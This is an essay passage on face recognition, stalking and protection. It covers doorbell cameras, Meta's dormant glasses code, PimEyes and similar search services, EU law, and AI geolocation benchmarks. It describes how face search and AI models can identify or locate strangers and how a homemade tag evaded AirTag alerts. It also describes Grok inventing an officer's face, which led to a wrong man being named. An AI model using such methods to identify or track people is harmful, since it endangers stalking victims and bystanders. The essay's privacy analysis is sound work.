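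The database at the Rose Bowl reportedly included hundreds of stalkers, and courts had probably not issued orders against all of them. A security team has good reason to worry about a man who has sent 200 letters and bought a plane ticket but hasn't yet done anything that would persuade a judge, and a list limited to people under court orders would leave him out. A venue could reasonably add him for one event because of specific threats, with a second person reviewing the evidence, but it would then be relying on its own judgement again.

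Even with an ideal list, scanning intrudes on the crowd's privacy, because the cameras scan everyone, including the many children in a pop audience. In Spain, court orders weren't enough to make Mercadona's scanning lawful. A venue can reduce the intrusion by announcing the scan when it sells tickets and immediately deleting the scans of people who aren't on the list, though it could still use the cameras with a longer list later.

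### Doorbells that know their visitors

Most people who fear a particular person don't have a security team, but many have a camera by the front door. Amazon's Ring began to offer face recognition in the United States and Canada in December 2025. Google's Nest cameras have a similar feature in both countries, as well as in Japan and Australia. The camera sends an alert with the person's name, rather than one saying only that someone is at the door.

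According to Ring's *Familiar Faces* page, the feature is off until the account owner turns it on. After that, when someone comes close enough for a clear view, the camera adds their face to a tab called New Faces. If the owner types in a name, the person becomes a Familiar Face and later alerts include that name. The library holds up to 50 profiles. Nest works similarly, according to Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*. It asks whether an unfamiliar face belongs to someone the household knows and stores snapshots if the answer is yes.

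A shop starts with a list and discards the faces of everyone not on it, whereas Ring builds its list from whoever comes to the door. Any courier or child selling biscuits can therefore have their face stored as a template before anyone in the household has decided to recognise them.

Ring deletes a New Face if its cameras don't recognise the person again within 30 days. This limits how long Ring keeps an occasional visitor's template, but a postwoman who comes every morning restarts the period each time, so hers may never expire even though nobody has named her. Ring deletes the whole library only when the cameras have recognised no one for 180 days, so in a house where people come and go, a named guest who visited once can stay in the library until the owner removes them.

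Ring and Google also store the templates differently:

| | Ring | Google Nest |
|---|---|---|
| Where templates are kept | Cloud | Camera memory in newer models, cloud in older ones |
| Who can manage the library | Account owner only | All members of the home, with limits for children |
| Where the feature is withheld | Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon), Quebec | Illinois |

Storing face templates in the camera makes it harder to collect them from many homes at once. Ring instead matches faces in the cloud, and owners can't use the feature with the company's end-to-end encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked whether police could compel Ring to find every camera that had seen a particular face. Ring (2025) answered no, and said that it isolates its databases and doesn't train models on the faces. These assurances are meaningful, but they describe Ring's current server setup,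 which the company could change.

Illinois requires written consent, which a doorbell has no practical way to get from a stranger. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* describes the Illinois exclusion as a precaution. Portland's rule targets private businesses in places open to the public, so Ring's exclusion of homes there also looks cautious. In these places, the companies dropped the feature rather than build a way for visitors to consent to it.

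Elsewhere they leave it to the owner to get consent. Amazon (2025) told the US senator Edward Markey that an in-app message reminds customers to follow any law that requires consent. It added that someone who appears in another person's recording should contact the device's owner. Markey objected that a person would have to make a separate request to every home they had visited. A courier with 150 stops a day could hardly do that, and most couriers wouldn't know which homes had the feature switched on.

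According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sued Over Ring Security Camera Facial Recognition Feature* (2026), Charles Sigwalt of Virginia has sued Amazon, claiming that Ring cameras collected his facial data when he visited friends and family. He wants to represent everyone in the United States in the same position. No court has yet ruled on his claim.

### What the doorbell adds for someone in danger

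Amazon presents the feature mainly as a way to reduce notifications. That could help a frightened person, because people who get 40 alerts a day stop reading them. If the phone stays silent when the children come home from school, the owner is more likely to look when it buzzes.

However, the system has gaps as a stalker alarm. Ring's instructions describe naming people from faces its cameras have already detected, so a woman may have to wait until her former husband has come to the door once before she can add him to the system. Ring's better cameras recognise faces at up to three or four metres and its older ones at about two, when he is already close to the door. A mask or sunglasses can prevent recognition. If several people arrive within a few seconds, Ring sends one alert naming the first person it recognises, so a man who follows a family friend up the path may not trigger a warning.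 Ring advises owners to keep alerts on for everyone so they don't miss important events, which removes much of the benefit of fewer alerts.

An ordinary motion alert with a picture would often do as well, because she knows his face and can recognise him with a glance at her phone. If he had broken a court order, she would show the police the recording rather than the name the software attached to it. Face recognition helps mainly when she is too busy or too tired of alerts to look.

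The same functions can work against someone who lives in the house. Ring lets the owner filter the video history by person. A controlling husband who owns the account knows his wife's face and can name it, so he could list each time she left and came back, and whom she was with. As a shared user, she might see the names in her own alerts, but she couldn't delete her profile. Google lets all members of a home open the face library, which gives her somewhat more control. But a man who forbids her to go out may also forbid her to touch the app.

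### Where the household exemption ends

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so nobody needs a legal basis to keep an address book or a family photo album. According to one of its recitals, the regulation still covers companies that provide the means for such private processing, which would include the operator of a doorbell's cloud service.

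The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted "purely" strictly in the data protection exemption for purely personal or household activity. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under the eaves of his house after people he couldn't identify had attacked his family and repeatedly broken the windows. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. In October 2007 somebody broke another window with a catapult, and the recording led to two suspects, one of whom challenged its legality. In 2014 the court held that the exemption didn't cover the camera because part of the area it filmed was public.

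Ryneš had a very sympathetic reason for his camera, and the court said that the law could take account of his interest in protecting his property, his health and his family's lives. Losing the exemption required him to justify the camera but not to take it down.

A camera that recognises faces is harder to justify legally than an ordinary one. The owner of an ordinary camera can rely on a legitimate interest, weighed against the interests of passers-by. If the household exemption does not cover face recognition, the owner must also meet one of the GDPR's conditions for using biometric data. One condition is explicit consent, which a friend may give, but the owner will not have asked strangers on the pavement for it.

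Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, recording a fenced garden that only the family regularly uses falls within the household exemption, as long as the camera doesn't cover any public space or neighbouring property. Few front doors are that secluded, but an owner can narrow the field of view or mask the pavement. A recognition range of three metres may then keep most matching on private land. The system would still process the face of a courier at the door, but the household would have a stronger claim to the exemption than Ryneš had.

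Britain kept the exemption and the reasoning. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court judge in Oxford held that a man's cameras, including a Ring doorbell, had breached data protection law in his dispute with a neighbour. The judge particularly criticised how far away they could pick up conversations. According to the complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com Inc*, Familiar Faces launched in Britain in April 2026, although Ring's own help page lists only the United States and Canada. A British owner watching for a violent former partner could perhaps rely on the condition for preventing unlawful acts, as Facewatch does, but that condition is unlikely to cover naming the neighbours' children.

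### NameTag

Unlike a doorbell camera, smart glasses can record wherever the wearer goes. Meta, which shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, has been developing a recognition feature for its Ray-Ban and Oakley smart glasses that it called NameTag. In February 2026 The New York Times reported on internal documents about the plan, according to which a "dynamic political environment" could leave Meta's critics preoccupied.

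The fullest public description of Meta's face-recognition system for its smart glasses comes from code already on people's phones. WIRED examined the companion app, which had more than 50 million downloads, and found that core parts of the system had been there since January, though they were dormant. Horne (2026) summarises the findings in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. One AI model detects a face in the camera's picture, another crops it and a third turns it into a template. The app would then compare that template with others stored on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. A security researcher who publishes as Buchodi separately analysed the Android app and also found a complete but inactive system, including a notification that read "Person Recognized", according to Space Daily's *Meta's smart glasses companion app was downloaded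 more than 50 million times* (2026).

Even when matching happens on the phone, the people the glasses can name depend on whose face templates are stored there. Futurism reports that WIRED found the store was set up to receive updates from Meta. If Meta sent only templates of friends who had agreed, the wearer would have a short and fairly harmless watchlist. If it sent a template for everyone with a public profile in the same city, the glasses could name strangers.

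The system would also have stored unrecognised faces locally, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). A May version of the app used the name "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met". To do that, the glasses have to save a face before the wearer knows whether it will be important, much as Ring does with its New Faces. A man could look at a woman on a train, save her face and get an alert the next time she sat nearby, even though he wouldn't know her name.

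Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features and said that nothing had shipped to consumers. No working feature had shipped, but the software had been on customers' phones for months. Meta also said that it wasn't building a central face database and would be fully transparent about any release. It removed the code in June, one day after WIRED's report, and denied that the two were connected.

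More than 70 advocacy groups objected to the plan. Their concerns included use by stalkers and abusers, and the lack of any practical way for bystanders to refuse a scan. According to Senator Markey's office, three US senators had asked Meta to say by 6 April 2026 whether people captured by the glasses could have their biometric data deleted. The glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but Horne notes that people have physically disabled it. The light also doesn't show whether the glasses are matching faces.

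After Meta removed the code, its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said in a July interview that the company was still exploring face recognition for the glasses. Cox (2026) reports in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* that the patent office published a Meta patent in August on a system that recognises people and compiles clips of an evening into a highlight reel. Companies patent many things they never sell, and by early December 2026 Meta had not announced a launch.

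Bosworth gave a better reason for the feature than highlight reels. He said that blind users ask above all to know who is in the room, meaning people they know. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that veterans with brain injuries want help remembering whom they are talking to and how they know them. For someone who can't see or remember a face, the feature would restore an ability that most people use without thinking.

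A much narrower design than the one in the code could serve those users. A blind woman can ask her friends whether she may save their faces, and most would gladly agree. The glasses would still have to scan everyone else in the room, but they could delete each non-match immediately. A man with memory loss may also want to save the face of someone he has just met, and he could ask that person on the spot. Neither user needs a store of unrecognised faces or a store that Meta can update.

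### People the stalker already knows

Most stalkers know their victims, so restricting recognition to "people I know" could still leave them able to recognise the people they stalk. The restriction would stop a wearer from learning a stranger's name, which is a serious protection.

In a 2010 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 66% of women who had ever been stalked named a current or former intimate partner as the stalker, 24% an acquaintance and 13% a stranger. These shares overlap because some women had had more than one stalker. Among men, 41% named a partner, 40% an acquaintance and 19% a stranger. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics, using a 2006 survey with different questions, found that nearly three in four victims knew their stalker in some way. These surveys are old and definitions of stalking vary, but it is hard to doubt that most victims know their stalker.

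Limiting face recognition to people the user knows therefore fails to protect the larger group of victims, those stalked by someone they know. A former boyfriend has photographs of the woman on his phone, has her in his contacts, and may be connected to her on the social network that a company would use to decide whom he "knows". He will easily pass any test based on familiarity.

It is less clear how much the glasses would help him, since he can already recognise her. He has to be close enough for the camera to see her, and a hidden tracking tag or spyware on her phone would give him far more information. Recognising a known person is more useful to a stalker when he can leave the camera in place and go elsewhere. A camera in a window opposite her flat could film the door all day and alert him when she comes home, where once he would have had to wait in a parked car.

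The victim might want to use the same technology to avoid her stalker. She could save his face and have her glasses warn her if he appeared in a crowd, where she might not notice him. He would never agree to that, so a rule that everyone whose face is saved must consent would block her alarm, though it works well for a blind user's friends. Without the rule, she could have her alarm, but he could also have his glasses alert him to her. The company could require a court order, which she can get against him and he would normally have no grounds to get against her. But it would then have to check court papers, and many victims never go to court.

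### A warning that names nobody

Phone makers have taken a different approach to stalking that uses tracking tags. A tracking tag, such as Apple's AirTag, is a small disc that people attach to keys or luggage. It sends out a Bluetooth signal, passing phones report where they detected it, and the owner sees the location on a map. A stalker can hide one in a handbag or car.

A victim's phone can detect a tracking tag from the same signal that reveals her position. Each tag broadcasts an identifier that changes often, so that strangers can't use it to track the owner. But when the tag has been away from its owner for a while, the identifier changes only about once a day. If the victim's phone keeps detecting the same identifier as she moves from home to work, it alerts her that an unknown tag is travelling with her. She can then see on a map where the tag has been with her, and make it play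 a sound to find it. iPhones have had these alerts since Apple launched the AirTag in 2021. In May 2024 Apple and Google introduced a shared standard that lets iPhones and Android phones detect compatible tags from either network.

The phone alerts the victim without identifying the stalker, naming the tag's owner, scanning any faces or requiring her to prove that she is in danger. Once she has found the tag, she can read its serial number, and the police can ask the manufacturer which account it belongs to. An AirTag may also show her the last digits of the owner's phone number, which can be enough to identify him if she knows him. A person with bad intentions gains almost nothing from receiving the alert, whereas a face match is as useful to him as to a victim.

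The alerts can go off needlessly or fail to go off. A friend's borrowed keys can trigger one. A husband who lives with his victim may spend so much time near the tag that her phone doesn't treat it as separated from its owner. In 2022 the security researcher Fabian Bräunlein built a homemade tag that switched among about 2,000 identifiers and tracked a willing iPhone user for more than five days without triggering an alert. Trackers that use satellite positioning and a mobile connection aren't part of these networks, so the phone doesn't scan for them.

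Something similar might be possible for glasses, which also use Bluetooth. A phone could warn its owner that the same pair had been near her in several places in one day. It couldn't detect whether the wearer had saved her face unless the manufacturer made the glasses broadcast that. The warning also wouldn't help against a camera in a window across the street, because the camera stays in one place.

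## Finding out who a stranger is

A woman who knows her stalker can add his face to a watchlist and wait for an alert. She has nobody to add if a stranger follows her off a train, or if a man she has met only online asks her for money. She may be able to find out who he is with an open search.

### Matching the picture and matching the face

One simple method of reverse image search shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square lighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Software compares two pictures by counting the places where their 64-digit strings differ. Saving a photo at a smaller size or lower quality changes few of the digits, so copies remain easy to find. Cropping changes more of them, so commercial engines also compare parts of pictures or use neural networks trained to group similar scenes.

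Face search ignores everything in the picture except the face. A 2021 Washington Post article, republished by the AI Incident Database, describes a 40-year-old German named Pete who uploaded to PimEyes a photo of himself drinking a beer on a train, taken 17 years earlier. PimEyes returned a recent YouTube video of him. The two images shared nothing but his face, so a reverse image search would almost certainly have missed the video.

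Some results come from pages that other people made without telling the person pictured. A French journalist in the same article found a photo of himself apparently asleep at a news conference, which he did not remember.

### PimEyes and its competitors

Two graduates of a Polish technical university built PimEyes as a hobby project and launched it in 2017. Its bots crawl the web for faces much as Google's do for pages. In 2020 the company said it had analysed 900 million faces. Its chief executive, Giorgi Gobronidze, put the total at no more than 2.1 billion in 2022, according to Bellingcat's *PimEyes*, a guide for investigators who work from public sources. On its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, the company now claims more than 10 billion images. One image can show several faces and one face can appear in many images, so the figures don't give an exact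 growth rate.

PimEyes says it doesn't search social media, but journalists from the German site Netzpolitik found pictures from Instagram, Twitter and TikTok in its results in 2020. PimEyes does index pornographic sites, which it says lets customers find intimate pictures posted without their consent.

Each result shows a similar face, the date PimEyes indexed it and a link to the page. The result doesn't include a name, but the page often does. Free users see the faces and only part of each web address. The cheapest subscription cost $29.99 a month in March 2026, according to Tools for Humans' *PimEyes review* (2023), which the site has since updated. That plan allows up to 75 searches a day and 10 alerts, which notify the subscriber when a matching face appears on a new page. In 2021 the same price covered 25 searches a day. The top plan now has unlimited searches and 500 alerts.

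The company claims 99.5% accuracy for the service in one place on its home page and 98% in another. It doesn't explain what it counted to get either figure, so they are no more informative than Facewatch's claim of 99.98%.

Competitors are more open about whom their customers want to find. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* is headed "Find People Online by Photo" and offers results from social media, mugshots and lists of sex offenders. The company calls a score of 90 or more a "certain match", though it warns on the same page that many unrelated people look alike. In an index of millions or billions of faces, the wrong person can easily score that high. FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* advertises a way to find one's own pictures, with plans from $5 a week. The service also searches mugshots and sex offender records, which few customers would need for that purpose.

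### Getting out of the index

Anyone can ask PimEyes to leave their face out of its results by sending a photo and a copy of an identity document. *Data Privacy Alert* (2024), from the Cook County State's Attorney, the prosecutor for the Chicago area, found that PimEyes gave contradictory instructions about the document. On the form, the company told people to leave their name visible, but in its privacy policy it told them to cover everything except the photo. The prosecutor advised people to cover the name.

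One opt-out request may not be enough, because a face template made from one photo doesn't match every other photo of the same person. PimEyes recommends several requests with different photos, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ethical use of facial recognition search site*. Even a successful request leaves the original pages online and doesn't affect other search engines. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, compared nine face search services in 2025, so a thorough person would have to repeat the process at least nine times, and some of the services hide who owns them.

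Running a search also carries risks for the searcher and the person in the picture. PimEyes says it never stores the images that users upload, but its alerts can't work unless it keeps at least a template of the face. Arntz (2026) reported in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* that ClarityCheck, a service for looking people up, left a database of 9 million images exposed. A woman who checks a date may therefore add his face to a collection that later leaks.

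### What people have found

In 2022 Cher Scarlett, an American software engineer, searched for her own face and found explicit pictures from when she was 19, which she said she had been coerced into making. US Senator Blackburn (2025), who has challenged PimEyes over privacy, cites CNN's report on Scarlett as evidence that the company's paid removal plans don't always work. The search gave Scarlett something she could act on, but anybody with a photo of her could have found the same pictures, possibly before she did.

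For someone checking a date, the most useful result is the man's photo on a page with another name. An empty result is much weaker evidence, because the service may have missed him or a scammer may have generated a face that belongs to nobody. A match in FaceCheck.ID's "scammers" category can also mislead, because scammers use stolen photos. The man in the picture may be the victim of the theft, and someone he really dates later may find him listed as a scammer.

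Americans reported losing $1.14 billion to romance scams in 2023, according to the FTC. The problem is serious, but that figure doesn't measure how often a search prevents a loss. PimEyes offered in 2021 to put the Washington Post in touch with satisfied customers, then said several weeks later that none would talk. The company said their cases were sensitive, which is believable for people who had been looking for intimate pictures. Still, the evidence that these searches protect people consists mostly of individual stories.

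The best-documented successes come from investigators. Bellingcat used PimEyes to help German journalists look for Daniela Klette, who had been in hiding for decades and was suspected of belonging to the Red Army Faction, a left-wing militant group. The search led to photographs of a woman at a capoeira club in Berlin. Police arrested Klette in the city in February 2024 and credited a tip from the public. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Conor Nolan, a photo researcher in London, found a suspect's mugshot from ten years earlier with one of his first searches.

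A victim of harassment could in principle do what Nolan did. She would need a clear photo of the man, and the search would reveal his name only if he appears with it on an indexed page. A name would be useful if she wanted a restraining order, because a court needs to know whom to restrain. If she goes to the police, they may need only the photo, and they can check a possible match against records she can't see. Bellingcat advises investigators never to rely on face search alone, but this is harder for someone who is frightened and working by herself.

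### The same search in other hands

On 4chan, an anonymous forum, subscribers to PimEyes regularly offered to run searches for other users. The security researcher Aaron DeVera told the Washington Post that almost all the photos showed women and girls. Some came from dating profiles, and others were pictures men had taken secretly. In October 2020 one user posted a collage with the title "Complete Exposure" and a woman's name. It included pictures of her in the classroom where she taught, her driving licence, her wedding announcement and her home address. Nobody could establish which of these came from PimEyes, or even whether all the photos showed the same woman.

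If the pictures were of her, a stalker could have used them to find her house, but any that weren't wrongly linked another woman's pictures to her name. Women face a particular form of this misidentification because the index includes pornography, and users have complained of results showing performers who looked nothing like the person they had searched for.

Some people expose strangers for entertainment. Michigan Public (2023) carried an NPR report on a TikTok video that identified a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert, who had done nothing except appear in public. The video stayed up for a time, although TikTok bans posts with personal information that could lead to stalking.

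PimEyes began blocking searches for children's faces in 2023, with an exemption for some human rights organisations, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023). It had banned more than 200 accounts over searches for children. PimEyes can block these searches because software can estimate age from a photo, but nothing in a photo of an adult woman shows whether she or her stalker is running the search.

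Neither side can produce a reliable count of cases, but complaints probably understate the harm more than testimonials understate the benefit. A customer who finds her own stolen pictures knows what the service did for her, while a woman whom a stranger identifies from a photo may never know that anyone searched for her.

### "Self-search only"

PimEyes responds to such cases by pointing to its terms, under which "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited" (quoted by Blackburn). In 2021 the company enforced this rule with a checkbox. It told CNN that it couldn't verify who was searching for a given face (*Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*).

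When Blackburn asked what measures the company took, it replied that users "agree to self-search only and legitimate personal use". In a second letter, in October 2025, she asked how the company audited that agreement and how many accounts it had closed for targeting officers. She had earlier pointed out that the company requires an identity document from people who want to leave the index but not from people who want to search it.

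PimEyes's products are difficult to reconcile with its rule. Hardly anyone needs 75 searches a day for their own face, and the company recommends the service on its home page to private investigators and security teams for "high-volume data auditing". In 2021 an online price calculator went up to 100 million searches a month. PimEyes also runs a separate, invitation-only platform for verified organisations such as police forces and banks, which suggests that it can check customers when it chooses to.

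PimEyes could enforce the rule by having users take a live picture with a phone and running the search only if that face matched the uploaded one. A determined stalker might defeat the check with a good fake, and the company would have to handle more biometric data, but casual searches for strangers would become much harder. Biometrics experts told Biometric Update that PimEyes should require something like this.

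Strict enforcement would have a drawback that the company's critics rarely discuss. Scarlett could still have found her own pictures, but the woman checking her date, the victim who wants to name a harasser and the journalists who looked for Klette could not have run their searches. All of them already break the rule as written, just as a stalker does. The rule protects people well only if searching for oneself is the sole protective use, and much of the demand for these services comes from people who want to search for somebody else.

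### Regulators and a moving address

In May 2021 the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings against PimEyes. Stefan Brink, the authority's head, warned that people could lose their anonymity altogether (LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021)).

A case in Hamburg has gone further but achieved little. Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained to the city's data protection authority in July 2020 after PimEyes failed to answer his requests to see and delete his data. In its decision of 7 November 2025, the authority considered PimEyes unlawful but limited itself to an "information letter", because the company appeared to be in Dubai and didn't respond to enquiries, according to PPC Land's *noyb sues Hamburg DPA as PimEyes keeps scanning faces unhindered*. During the proceedings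 PimEyes had also given addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

A week before that decision, Blackburn quoted the company as saying that authorities "identified no violations of applicable data protection law". The company still describes the service as GDPR compliant on its home page.

On 30 April 2026 Marx sued the Hamburg authority with the support of the privacy group noyb. noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* argues that the regulator could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data or act against its Georgian managing director. Ordering service providers to delete data looks the most promising for stopping the searches, because a hosting company can be located and has a reason to comply. *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), the Chaos Computer Club's announcement of the lawsuit, also calls for measures against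 service providers.

Fines alone may change little. Greece and Italy each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, but a company without an office or assets in the EU can be slow to pay.

American law has affected Clearview more than PimEyes. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. A federal court in Illinois also refused to dismiss claims over Clearview's collection of more than 3 billion photos, as Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI* reports. That case ended in 2025 with a settlement that gave the people affected a stake in the company.

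PimEyes says it offers no service in Illinois. But in April 2023, staff at the Cook County prosecutor's office opened the site on an Illinois computer and found pictures of four residents, one of them a private citizen. Biometric Update's *Amazon immune to BIPA this time, biometric privacy suit filed against PimEyes* reported a lawsuit under the state's biometric privacy law the same year.

### The EU's ban on scraping faces

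Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* passes the rule on to the company's customers. Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

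The ban covers the core of a face search engine's business, because a bot that collects every face it finds has no target. PimEyes advertises more than 50 million index updates a day, so it can hardly argue that it finished its database before the law took effect. The Act makes no exception for search engines whose customers want to protect themselves. Like the Spanish decision on Mercadona, it does not weigh the protective benefit.

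Many practices fall outside the ban, however. The European Commission's guidelines treat collecting pictures of particular people as targeted, so the ban doesn't cover a man who gathers every photo of his former girlfriend or an activist who does the same for 200 named officials. Data protection law may still apply to both. The ban also applies to the people who build or expand the database, not to a customer who uploads a stranger's photo. Reverse image search remains lawful because its index needn't recognise faces, and a general AI model that works out where someone took a photo may not use a face database.

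The Act covers companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. But a regulator that couldn't get an answer from a company in Dubai under one law will have the same trouble under another.

### I-XRAY

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, released a video of I-XRAY, a system that connected Meta's camera glasses to publicly available services. When the wearer looked at a stranger, a phone could display the person's name and sometimes an address, a phone number and the names of relatives. In one scene Ardayfio greets a woman at a station as though they had met through a local foundation, and she takes him for an acquaintance.

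The students didn't release their code, and they published advice on how people can remove themselves from the databases they had used. Their video shows successes, so it provides no error rate. They reduced the time and effort a search requires but didn't improve face recognition itself. The users on 4chan had to take a photo, upload it and read through the results, by which time the woman was usually gone. I-XRAY delivered a name while the person was still there, and the wearer could use the information to win that person's trust.

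The system depended on an open index of faces. Without one, the students could have recognised only people whose pictures they had already collected, much like the owner of a doorbell camera. The glasses were the least essential part, since a phone camera could have taken the picture.

### Places and clues without a face

A general AI model can draw conclusions from a photo without comparing faces. Jin, Li and Sun (2026) tested this in *VeilLens* with 1,454 images and more than 20,000 calls to AI models. In their scenario, an attacker has only a shared picture, without the location data that cameras often store in the file. The model must estimate the location from clues such as architecture and fragments of signs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model, came within 500 metres of the correct location for 40.2% of the images in the location test.

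That is close enough for a stalker to search the area on foot for the right balcony. The figure applies to pictures the researchers chose themselves, and a photo of a bare bedroom wall would be much harder to place. Newer models are probably more accurate.

The same ability can protect people. VeilLens uses a model to find and mark the details in a picture that give away its location, then replaces the ones the user selects. It checks the result and repeats the process if clues remain. Gemini could still place 14.6% of the treated images within 500 metres. Simply editing the pictures with the image generator GPT-Image-2 reduced the figure to 17.4%, so most of the benefit didn't require the longer procedure. In a small study, 25 participants preferred the protected version in 106 of 150 responses, which suggests that the edits didn't spoil the photos.

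*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can connect scattered clues, such as location, to one person. The benchmark uses 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description, and links their faces and names to details such as addresses and travel. Four of its nine tasks test whether a model can notice and extract private information. The other five require it to reason about a person, for instance by deciding whether two images show the same individual, or by moving from a face to a place and then to an identity.

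Sun and colleagues tested 53 models and report that 60% of widely used ones could do this kind of reasoning, with accuracy of up to 80%. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, had a combined reasoning score of 0.874 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone can download that model and run it themselves, so no company can refuse the request. The test counted refusals as failures, so a low score can reflect refusals as well as inability.

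The researchers gave the models the relevant material, which makes the task much easier than identifying a stranger on a train, where somebody first has to find the right few pages among billions. Face search finds those pages, and a model can then do the reading that used to take a patient stalker an evening. It would save as much time for someone checking whether a date's stories are consistent.

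### Naming masked officers

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have often worn masks during arrests since 2025. Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist in the Netherlands, founded a website called ICE List in June 2025 to publish their names. By late August he and his volunteers had used PimEyes to identify at least 20 officers, according to Blackburn's summary of a Politico report. Skinner said the method could work if 35% of a face was visible.

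Bellingcat found in its own tests that PimEyes struggled with masks. Both accounts may be accurate, because the eyes and forehead provide some identifying information, but a template made from part of a face is easier to confuse with a stranger's. The result is worse if software invents the missing part. After an ICE officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, people asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove the officer's mask from a video image. An expert told NPR that such tools "hallucinate facial details" (NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026)).

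Internet users attached the AI-generated face to the name Steve Grove. One man of that name owned a gun shop in Missouri and had nothing to do with the shooting, according to *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026). Meta removed his Facebook account and rejected his appeal, PolitiFact reported. People also suspected the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, who has the same name. Reporters identified the real officer, Jonathan Ross, through court records of an earlier incident.

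Protective use means preventing harm to the searcher or to people in their care. Some searches for an officer might meet that definition. If a masked man without a badge orders a woman into an unmarked car, she urgently needs to know whether he is an officer or a kidnapper. But his name is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish that he has the authority he claims. She is also unlikely to have time to upload his photo, and a search the next day can't prevent what he has already done.

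Most of these searches are better described as attempts to hold an officer accountable for using force, which people generally can't do if nobody knows who he is. The strongest objection is that an injured person can often pursue a claim without knowing the officer's name. Claims for injuries by federal employees are usually brought against the government itself, and the agency knows whom it sent to an address. But this depends on the agency cooperating. In Good's case, federal authorities denied Minnesota's investigators access to the evidence, which makes it easier to understand why people wanted to find the officer themselves.

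ICE also uses face recognition to identify strangers. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, officers were told in a leaked email to use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, on people whose identity they didn't know. It is reasonable to object when officers can identify everyone they stop and nobody can identify them, but that objection is about power and fairness, and it doesn't make searching for an officer's identity self-defence.

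Publishing an officer's name goes further than finding it, because a lawyer or a reporter can use the name without giving it to everyone who might want to attack him. Blackburn cites a government claim that assaults on ICE officers had risen by nearly 700% by July 2025. The increase was from only about ten assaults in the comparable period, and the figure doesn't show that any attacker had found his victim through a website. The risk is still clear, particularly for relatives who share the officer's surname and address.

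It also matters whether someone is listed for their conduct, such as beating a handcuffed man on video, or only for working for ICE. The second kind of listing resembles Madison Square Garden's ban on lawyers, which depended on their employer. The comparison isn't perfect, since officers can use force in the state's name and the public has a claim to know who they are that it doesn't have with lawyers. That claim is strong for an officer who makes arrests and weak for someone in the payroll department.

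Restricting face search would keep fewer names secret than Blackburn hopes. In January 2026 a Homeland Security employee gave Skinner information on about 4,500 immigration staff, and in October a non-profit published 41,191 of the department's records, with names and phone numbers (Manríquez, 2026, *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online*). A witness can't tell from a leaked staff list who was behind the mask, so some will still use face search. A number printed large on every uniform would let the witness report the right officer without a face search, and the agency could keep the officer's name from the public until someone had examined the complaint.

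## Why the purpose cannot be read from the request

PimEyes allows customers to search only for their own faces and takes their word that they do. A company that wanted to allow protective searches for other people but block harmful ones would have to find out why each customer was searching, most obviously by asking.

Suppose somebody gives an AI assistant or a search service the name and photo of a former partner and asks where that person lives now, "to stay safe". A woman whose ex-husband has threatened her might send this request because she wants to avoid his part of town. A violent man whose wife has fled might send it too, and the answer could get her killed. A sceptic would argue:

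1. A protective request and a harmful one can be the same, word for word.
2. The provider sees only the request.
3. A false reason costs nothing to give.
4. So the stated purpose can't decide who gets an answer.

The conclusion is right, but the second and third premises are only partly true, and providers have more information than the sceptic suggests.

### The same words

Phone-tracking apps raised this problem before face search did. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of Android's defences against stalkerware, points out that an app for finding a lost phone can also be used to track a wife. Chatterjee and others, who studied the software abusers use to spy on partners, explained in 2018 that antivirus programs aren't enough to stop it because they mostly look for malicious code. A family locator on a victim's phone runs the code its developer intended. *A Global Survey of Android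 Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) notes that these apps are easy to find in official stores because they have legitimate uses, such as locating children.

How a seller describes an app does not reliably show why someone buys it. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) cites an analysis of spyware marketing in which several apps advertised for monitoring children were also advertised for spying on partners.

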